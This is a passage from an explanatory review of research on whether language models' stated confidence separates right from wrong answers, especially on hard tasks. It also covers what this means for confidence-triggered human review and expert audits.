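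The reply needs adjusting because the noise in people was random error. Xu and colleagues ran their models on a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so a model would give almost the same confidence each time. But the derivation uses only the correlation between confidence and success, so it applies whether that correlation is weak because of chance or because the reported confidence depends on irrelevant things, such as an assigned role.

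The hard-easy effect can therefore carry over to models as a prediction that, on average, a model's confidence will usually be too high where it gets more answers wrong. This doesn't predict the size of the effect, and the LifeEval results show that it can be nearly absent in some models. The same arithmetic produces the Dunning-Kruger pattern between weak and strong models, without assuming a dual burden.

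Chhikara's main experiment illustrates that remedies for overconfidence are harder to transfer from people to models than predictions are. Psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternative answers, so he gave models the correct answer to each question mixed with three plausible wrong ones. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.04. However, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, because picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one. Its average confidence was probably close to 80% without the options and was between 70% and 77% with them. The remedy appears to have worked mostly by making the questions easier, since the model's confidence changed little.

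## Whether a model's confidence still ranks its answers on tasks too hard for it

A model's confidence is usually too high on tasks where it makes many mistakes, but a rule that sends its low-confidence answers to a person for review can still work. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 tasks right, and reports 95% confidence on those 30 and 85% on the other 70. It is overconfident by 58 points on average, yet sending every answer below 90% for review would catch every mistake.

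Discrimination therefore matters more than average overconfidence on hard tasks, and the dual-burden account is a reason to expect discrimination to fail there. If a model needs the same knowledge to judge an answer as to produce it, a model without that knowledge will answer wrongly with high confidence.

### The dual-burden account as a claim about models

If the Dunning-Kruger account applies to models, a model's confidence should separate its right and wrong answers less well on harder tasks, and the decline should be larger than the model's lack of information can explain. McIntosh and colleagues found no sign of this extra decline in people.

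The response-criteria model shows how much separation is lost through lack of information alone. If d again measures how far the evidence tends to point toward the right answer, and p is the share of questions a judge gets right, then:

AUROC = (Φ(√2 × d) − p²) / (2p(1 − p))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and p = Φ(d).

| Share right on two-choice questions of equal difficulty | AUROC of a judge who uses all the evidence |
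|---|---|
| 60% | 0.58 |
| 70% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.86 |

Even this judge discriminates poorly on hard questions. An AUROC that falls as two-choice questions get harder is therefore evidence that a model is unusually bad at recognizing its own errors only if it falls below these figures. Whatever the cause, though, an AUROC of 0.58 gives little help in choosing which answers to check.

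The figures also assume that the judge learns nothing by looking at the answer again, which is false for many tasks. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but multiplying 89 by 97 to check the answer is easy. A programmer can run a program to see whether it works. A model could fail at most tasks of this kind and still identify which attempts had failed.

Other mistakes are much harder for a model to catch. If it has learned the wrong date for a battle, that date will still look right when it checks its answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models also tend to trust answers that appear as their own. So whether judging is easier than answering depends on the task and on what the model can use to check its work.

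### Early evidence from Anthropic

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly without instruction tuning. They had a model answer a question and then measured P(True), the probability the model gave that its answer was true. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, story completion, math word problems and short programs.

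Without examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers. With 20 worked examples, it became reasonably well calibrated, but discrimination improved less. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before it judged one of them also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and this gap grew with the size of the model. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that checking improves faster than answering as models grow. The gap is weak evidence for this, because it can grow with accuracy alone. Suppose a model accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If 5% of its answers are right, 17% of those it accepts are right, a gap of 12 points. If 30% of its answers are right, 63% of those it accepts are right, a gap of 33 points, although the model separates right from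 wrong no better than before. Their other measures of self-evaluation are better evidence, since most of them also improved with size.

Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may be close to the limit of what it can tell apart. This fits the dual-burden account, since a model is least able to detect its own mistakes.

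They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly, and called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". The model answered each training question 30 times, and the target was the share of answers that were right. One version of the largest model learned only from trivia, and another learned from trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python programming. The table shows the AUROC for separating questions that the model usually got right from the rest.

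| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The version trained on trivia discriminated better than chance on all four unfamiliar tasks, but much less well on three of them than on trivia. It was also poorly calibrated there, mostly because its predictions were too low. The version trained on four tasks was instead overconfident on the word problems. Both versions discriminated less well on unfamiliar tasks, but the direction of their average error depended on their training.

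A predictor like this might learn only which questions are hard in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looked at trivia questions that only one of them got right. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions that only it got right and 41% on those that only the other got right. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%. So the predictions contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

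### Hard questions and wrong answers

A model can have a high AUROC just by being less confident on hard questions. In an example from *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first question right nine times and the second once. Its confidence is always 1 on the first question and always 0 on the second. The AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 answers but 0.5 for each question separately. This model's confidence would be very useful for ranking its answers to a mixture of such questions, but useless if all the questions were like the second one.

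Researchers can ask an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, to estimate after each step how likely it is to succeed in the end. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that a score pooled over all these estimates mixes the agent's ability to predict the outcome with the effects of the task's difficulty and how far the agent has got.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a test that removes much of the effect of difficulty by comparing only attempts at questions with the same difficulty score. Across nine benchmarks and four models, stated confidence still separated right from wrong attempts with an average AUROC of 0.74, and 0.78 on the agent benchmarks. This is encouraging evidence that models' confidence reflects more than which questions are hard. But a question can be harder for one model than its score implies, so some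 of this separation may still come from recognising difficulty. The average also doesn't show how the separation changes from easy questions to hard ones.

A good overall score can hide failures in particular subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions. One model had an AUROC of 0.71 overall and 0.89 on applied subjects, but 0.49 on natural science, where its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. With 33 models and several subjects, luck alone will produce some low scores, so this doesn't prove that the model can't recognize its errors in science.

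A model may also have information about difficulty that its stated confidence barely shows. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), small models gave 87% to 97% of their answers confidence ratings at the top of the scale. Their AUROC still ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, because they gave their few lower ratings somewhat more often to wrong answers. The average confidence of several models also followed the difficulty of the questions moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.50.

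### Agents that predict their own success

Long tasks are a better test of the dual-burden account, because current models still fail at many of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though the Claude models seemed to be improving.

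In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and deducting $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose, although its discrimination did not improve. A model that accepted contracts at random would have made nothing on average. Sonnet's estimates must therefore have contained useful information from the start, but it had failed to use that information well because it accepted too many contracts.

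They then gave ten models 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and asked for a new estimate after each tool call. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination improved at first, because their confidence rose fastest on tasks they went on to solve, then worsened as their confidence rose on the other tasks too. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the rest.

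Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model did the work, and other copies estimated its chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some saw the finished solution, and some had to look for bugs in the solution before estimating.

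| Model | Tasks solved | AUROC before the work | AUROC after seeing the solution | AUROC after looking for bugs | Overconfidence before the work | Overconfidence after seeing the solution | Overconfidence after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | +35 points | +39 points | +26 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | +37 points | +34 points | +20 points |
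| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | +77 points | +55 points | +40 points |

Discrimination was poor throughout. For all three models, it was slightly worse among the copies that saw the solution than among those that saw only the task. It should have been much better if checking code were easier than writing it. With 100 tasks the margins of error are wide, for example 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-5.2-Codex before the work, and none of these differences is significant. The copies that saw the solution also couldn't run tests on it, which ruled out the easiest way of checking it.

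One task, which required a new dark-mode setting in a web browser, shows how a lack of knowledge can affect both the work and the check. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as the possibility that it might not know the setting's exact name. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates while the work was in progress. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, so the model went from overconfident to underconfident. Its estimates fell on nearly all tasks, including those it went on to solve, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52.

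Looking for bugs made all three models less overconfident, much as people became less overconfident when Koriat and colleagues asked them for reasons against their answers. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful solutions and 12 points on failed ones, so the bug search did not make its estimates better at separating the two. Claude Opus 4.5 lowered its estimates by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, and Gemini 3 Pro by 5 and 18. The larger drops on failures would help to separate right from wrong solutions, but the difference between successes and failures is not statistically significant for either model.

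### A graduate economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem that included a red herring, a short passage that looks relevant but does not affect the answer. The models answered each version five times with a request to explain and five times without, which produced 45,402 scored answers. Another model graded most of them against the worked solutions, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

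The models got 59% of the original problems right, with the weakest model at 27% and the strongest at 83%. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason at length by default were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by about as much as that of the others.

In separate requests, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table divides the 2,157 model-problem pairs into four groups by the model's rating of the original version.

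| Model's rating of the problem | Right on the original | Right with the red herring | Loss | Pairs in which the model never solved the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 (easiest) | 67% | 49% | 18 points | 14% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 68% | 53% | 14 points | 13% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59% | 49% | 10 points | 20% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 (hardest) | 38% | 32% | 6 points | 42% |

The models did much worse on the group of problems they rated hardest. Across the other three groups, their ratings barely tracked their success, and they did no better on the problems they rated easiest than on the next group. The correlation between difficulty rating and accuracy was only −0.185. Treating the four groups as four levels of confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.60 on the original problems, or about 0.54 without the hardest group.

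The red herring lowered accuracy most on the problems that the models rated easy, partly because a model that never solved the original problem could not score any lower with a red herring added. Pairs in which the model never solved the original were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. When Akimitsu left out these pairs, the drop in accuracy still shrank as rated difficulty rose, but the trend was only marginally significant. It was no longer significant after leaving out every pair in which the model solved the original less than 20% of the time. The evidence that red herrings lower accuracy is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do so most on problems rated easy.

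Akimitsu also reports that models rated problems with the red herring 0.18 points easier than the originals on the ten-point scale, and describes this as greater confidence. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.071), and a difficulty rating doesn't measure confidence in an answer. But the margin of error rules out a rise in rated difficulty of more than about 0.02 points, so the models did not rate these problems as noticeably harder, although they got far fewer of them right.

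The answers themselves showed little sign of the damage. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in 85% of replies with the red herring and 86% without it. Repeated answers to the same problem also agreed about as often with the red herring as without it. An organisation that measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers would therefore have missed most of the damage.

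This is a single-author preprint on one subject, and the models rated the problems without trying to solve them. The ratings therefore measure how well a model can judge difficulty from reading a question. The dual-burden account is about whether a model can recognise a wrong answer after writing it, which the preprint did not test.

### Visible and hidden difficulty

Some questions make their difficulty clear. LifeEval's questions, for example, state how close the guess must be, and the confidence of the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested closely tracked that difficulty. Factual questions seldom contain such a cue, and Ghosh and Panday found only weak correlations between confidence and correctness on ordinary tests.

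The difficulty of perceptual tasks is also visible, because a small difference is harder to judge than a large one. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) used two such tasks, judging differences in contrast and categorising shapes. The strength of the visible signal alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95 on the first task and 0.91 on the second. Adding confidence based on the model's token probabilities raised these figures to 0.97 and 0.92, so confidence added only a little information beyond the visible difficulty. The model was 96% accurate on the first task and 93% on the second, so both were well within its ability.

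Difficulty is hidden when a problem looks like ones the model can solve but contains something that makes the usual method fail. The red herrings in the economics problems had this effect, as did the browser setting whose name the model did not know. Gigerenzer and colleagues described the same effect in people, whose usual cues point to the wrong city on some quiz questions.

Good results on visible difficulty do not show that a model can cope with hidden difficulty, because the two require different information. A model can lower its confidence on questions that look hard if it has learned which kinds of question are hard, even if it has no information about whether its own answer is right. LifeEval cannot test for that information, since none of its guesses is simply right or wrong. When the difficulty is hidden, the question looks no harder than usual, so the model has to find a fault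 in its own answer or reasoning. A model's confidence could track difficulty perfectly on LifeEval and still be as high on an economics question that misled it as on one it answered correctly.

A researcher could test this directly with Akimitsu's paired problems by asking the model for its confidence after each answer and checking whether that confidence falls when the red herring leads it to a wrong answer.

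## Which lessons hold when confidence decides what people review

A review trigger can fail on hard tasks even if the model's confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as it does on easy ones. Suppose 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong answers skip review. Suppose also that the model gets 90% of 1,000 easy questions right and 40% of 1,000 hard ones. The last column of the table shows a worse case, where wrong answers to hard questions skip review as often as right ones.

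| | Easy | Hard | Hard, no discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 600 | 600 |
| Right answers that pass | 810 | 360 | 360 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 40 | 240 | 540 |
| All answers that pass unreviewed | 850 | 600 | 900 |
| Share of these that are wrong | 4.7% | 40% | 60% |
| Errors that reach a person | 60 of 100 | 360 of 600 | 60 of 600 |

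The jump from 4.7% to 40% does not require a loss of discrimination, since the trigger sends 60% of the errors to review on both sets. The model makes six times as many errors on the hard set, so six times as many get through, along with fewer right answers. If confidence also stops separating right from wrong answers, reviewers see only 60 of the 600 errors.

Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, derive how much a trigger raises accuracy. Let p be the share of all answers that are right, R the share of right answers that clear the trigger, and D the gap between R and the share of wrong answers that clear it. Then:

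gain in accuracy = p(1 − p)D / (R − (1 − p)D)

On the hard set, the gain is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 / (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.20, so accuracy rises from 40% for all answers to 60% for those that pass. If D is zero, there is no gain at any level of accuracy. The hard answers that pass would be as reliable as the easy ones only if no more than 3% of wrong answers cleared the trigger.

Alves and Vermeersch found a similar effect with a classifier that uses a small model's internal activity. They set a threshold for skipping review on one set of questions, where the model got 81% right, and applied it unchanged to six new sets, where the model got 65% right. Accuracy among the answers that passed the threshold fell from 95% to 88%. Their published rates imply that about 17% of wrong answers passed on the original questions and about 16% on the new ones, while the share of right answers that passed fell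 from 76% to 63%. If both rates had stayed the same, accuracy among the passing answers would still have fallen to about 89%, so nearly all of the drop came from the model making more errors. With a new threshold chosen to restore 95% accuracy, only 20.7% of the new answers could skip review, compared with 62.1% of the original ones.

*LLM Performance Predictors* decides when to trigger a review by weighing the cost of a missed error against the cost of the review. If a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $50, reviewing an answer is worthwhile when it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. In the example, the organisation should therefore review every hard answer but skip the easy answers that pass. To know this, it has to know that 40% of the hard answers that pass are wrong.

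Confidence can still save work on tasks where a model makes many errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) used a model to work out the successive treatments of 136 patients. When clinicians reviewed the least confident answers first, they had to check 62.2% of the patients before the remaining errors fell to 5%, compared with 81.9% when they reviewed in random order. With the paper's own selection method, they had to check 44.6%.

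### Lessons that hold

An organisation should measure overconfidence and discrimination separately at each level of difficulty, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In one experiment in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on its own answers to mathematics problems, with more suitable confidence attached. On eight question sets outside mathematics, its ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.66 to 0.61, so its confidence became more accurate as a probability but less useful for choosing which answers to check. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was consistently too high but still useful for ranking.

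An average over easy and hard questions can be just as misleading. After a different kind of training that rewarded accurate confidence, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

An organisation should measure a model's skill on different questions from those it uses to score the model's confidence, because reusing the same questions will distort both results. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of 20 kinds of task and always reports 80% confidence, and an organisation checks 25 answers of each kind. The highest-scoring kind will probably score 92% or more by luck alone. The model will look underconfident on that kind of task, and if the organisation stops reviewing it, it will expect at most 8% errors and get 20%. Checking a second set of answers would reveal the mistake.

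The way researchers define difficulty can cause a similar problem. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set a threshold on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. When the model's own token probabilities defined which questions were hard, the threshold used the same probabilities and rejected every hard question, so the measured risk of error was zero. When a second model's score defined which were hard, some answers passed, and the risk was 0.233, well above the target.

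A confidence correction fitted on easy tasks will usually fail on hard ones. The correction is based on how often answers with a given confidence are right. According to the response-criteria account, that rate is lower for harder questions, so a correction fitted on easy questions overstates accuracy on hard ones.

Gu and colleagues measured the size of this failure. They had each model solve every problem 16 times, gave more weight to solutions that a separate model rated highly, and used the winning answer's share of the total weight as the confidence in that answer. Using 200 checked answers to school word problems, they set a confidence threshold meant to let through wrong answers on no more than 10% of all questions. They then applied the threshold to a harder set of math problems.

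| Model | Right on easier set | Right on harder set | Wrong answers let through on harder set | The same, after resetting with 25 checked hard answers | Answers that passed on harder set | The same, after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 91% | 59% | 41% | 6% | 99% | 19% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 87% | 62% | 26% | 8% | 86% | 41% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 73% | 72% | 7% | 5% | 70% | 62% |

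The threshold worked for the model for which both sets were about equally hard and failed badly for the other two. For Gemma-4-E4B, wrong answers skipped review on 34% of the questions, against a target of 5%. Twenty-five checked hard answers were enough to bring the errors back under control, but far fewer answers could then skip review.

### Lessons that hold only in part

Kruger and Dunning's logic lesson suggests that training in a skill improves self-insight. The closest test on models offers little support for this. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for right answers. On eight mathematics sets, its accuracy rose from 59% to 64%, but its AUROC rose only from 0.72 to 0.73. Outside mathematics, accuracy fell slightly, AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.64, and ECE rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

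Training a model's confidence directly worked better. In one version, the reward for each answer was:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is −0.45 for reporting 90% and 0.04 for reporting 20%, which is the highest average possible. This reward raised AUROC to 0.82 in mathematics but only to 0.69 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues tested five reward methods. In mathematics, four clearly improved discrimination, while the fifth left it below that of the untrained model.

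These methods are limited because a model learns only from the confidence numbers it produces. Before training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, so the training rarely had a low number to reward. Wang and colleagues prove that the less often a model writes a number, the less training can change that frequency. When they first trained the model on examples that used the whole scale, all five methods discriminated better between right and wrong answers.

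It is less clear whether such training helps on unfamiliar tasks. Yax and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on factual questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the models' confidence followed their true accuracy. In other subjects, it followed how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others, so a model that kept favouring the same wrong answer would still be confident. *CALIBER* (2026) reports more encouraging results, as its training on mathematics also reduced calibration error on expert science questions and trivia, for models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. However, this is evidence about calibration, and the trigger also needs discrimination.

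Asking models why they might be wrong reduces their overconfidence, as it did for people in Koriat and colleagues' experiment, but it may not help people choose which answers to review. When Kaddour and colleagues told models to look for bugs in a finished solution before estimating its chance of success, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. The average cost of each check rose from $0.23 to $0.52. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by almost the same amount on successful and failed solutions, so an organisation could get much the same result at no extra cost by raising the confidence threshold below which people review answers by that amount. The bug search is worth paying for only if it lowers confidence more on wrong answers. Results from the other models suggest that it does, but the evidence is too weak to rely on.

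Longer reasoning does not replace looking for errors. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts are in statements about climate and health. Reasoning models got 48.7% right, and giving them more room to reason made them more overconfident. Models that could search for evidence got 89.3% right. If a model lacks a fact, further reasoning may only produce more reasons for its existing answer. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models did better in their experiments, and suggest that prompting or training models to criticise their own answers could improve calibration, but they did not test this.

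### Lessons that do not carry over

Explaining overconfidence by motive does not help an organisation decide when a model's confidence should trigger a review. A manager who believes that a person exaggerates to look good might reward honesty or make mistakes less embarrassing, but nobody has found such a motive in models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models place extra trust in their own answers, which can look like pride, but this extra trust shrank when the researchers moved the answer to the user's part of the conversation. The reward in Wang and colleagues' training did change the confidence that models reported, but it worked by adjusting the model's parameters over many examples, which is quite different from persuading someone to be candid.

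Models of equal skill can also differ greatly in calibration, so a comparison of averages across models, like the one *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* makes for six models, can show that weak models tend to be overconfident without showing that a particular model is overconfident on a particular task. On LifeEval, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 3 guessed about equally well, but their ECEs were 0.025 and 0.267. Every confidence Claude Haiku 3 stated was a multiple of 5%, compared with 18% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a threshold can be set much more finely for Gemini.

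The inference can also fail in the other direction, because a model that is strong overall can still report unreliable confidence on some tasks. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the three models that Xu and colleagues tested. When it gave answers and confidence together, its ECE was 0.03 on school biology but 0.49 on expert chemistry, where it got 35% right.

### The shortage of checked answers to hard tasks

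An organisation can correct a model's confidence on hard tasks only if it has checked answers to hard tasks. Such answers are scarce because checking them takes expert time, which is also why the organisation wants to use confidence to decide what people review. School mathematics and trivia come with answer keys, but they are the wrong tasks to learn from.

Reviewers ordinarily see only the answers whose confidence falls below the trigger, which are a biased sample. In the hard example, they would check 400 answers and find 360 of them wrong, but they would not see the 240 wrong answers that passed without review. Alves and Vermeersch therefore recommend that people also review some of the high-confidence answers.

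Researchers have tried to reduce the number of checks needed. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) made a model uncertain, for example by having it unlearn material, and trained classifiers on that uncertainty. The classifiers' calibration improved on hard questions and was no worse than the original model's on a set of easy ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's repeated answers instead of checked answers. This method was better calibrated than token probabilities when the language of the questions changed, but its mathematical guarantee does not hold when new questions differ from those used for calibration. Both methods may reduce the number of expert checks needed, but a new task still needs some checks to show whether the methods work there.

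The number of checks needed depends on the target, and more checks can make a trigger both safer and cheaper to run. Gu and colleagues' method needs at least 19 checked answers for a 5% error target and 9 for a 10% target, and with fewer it lets nothing through. On the hardest mathematics set, the share of answers that could be let through at the 5% target was still rising at 200 checks. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) simulated a related decision, in which a model either accepts its own verdict or sends the case to GPT-6. With 384 checked cases instead of 96, the measured risk fell from 5.2% to 2.9%, and the typical share of cases sent to GPT-6 fell from 32% to 13%.

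### What 100 expert checks can show

A random audit gives an organisation evidence that the review queue cannot. It draws answers at random from those that passed and has experts check them. For a sample of n answers, the margin of error at the 95% level is about:

1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n)

Here e is the share of checked answers that are wrong. If 40 of 100 are wrong, the margin is 9.6 percentage points. The formula is less accurate when errors are rare, so this table uses exact calculations.

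| Wrong answers among 100 checked | Plausible range for all answers that passed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 10 | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 20 | 12.7% to 29.2% |
| 40 | 30.3% to 50.3% |

With 100 checks, the organisation can easily tell the easy case in the example from the hard one, but it cannot tell whether the true error rate is 5% or 8%. Even 100 right answers in a row do not rule out an error rate of 3%. To halve the margin of error, the organisation needs four times as many checks.

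To estimate discrimination, the organisation has to sample from all the answers, including those below the trigger. In the hard example, 100 random answers would include about 40 right and 60 wrong. If 40% of the wrong answers cleared the trigger, the margin would be about 12 points, so the audit could easily distinguish this from the worst case, in which 90% clear it. An AUROC of 0.75 would have a margin of about 0.10, so it would show that confidence is better than chance, but an AUROC of 0.60 could not be distinguished from 0.50. The estimate is less precise on easy tasks, where 100 answers with only 10 errors give a margin of about 0.13.

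Splitting the sample by difficulty makes each estimate less precise. An organisation that spreads 100 checks equally over four levels of difficulty has 25 at each, and the margin of error for accuracy can reach 20 percentage points. If the easy tasks already have checked answers, it should devote most of the expert time to the hardest level where it wants to accept answers without review. New kinds of task and new versions of the model need fresh checks, since the earlier sample did not include them.

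The margins also assume that the experts are right. If 4.7% of the answers that pass are wrong, and experts misjudge 5% of all the answers they check, the audit would report an error rate of about 9%, nearly twice the true figure. Gu and colleagues found an extreme case with the model Qwen3-14B. On 35 of 1,300 mathematics problems, all 16 of its solutions agreed on an answer that the automatic grader marked wrong, but at least 24 of those answers were right. For example, the grader had rejected −1/4 because the answer key gave −0.25. Rechecking the answers marked wrong would catch such mistakes with little work, but finding wrong answers that the experts accepted would mean rechecking the rest too.
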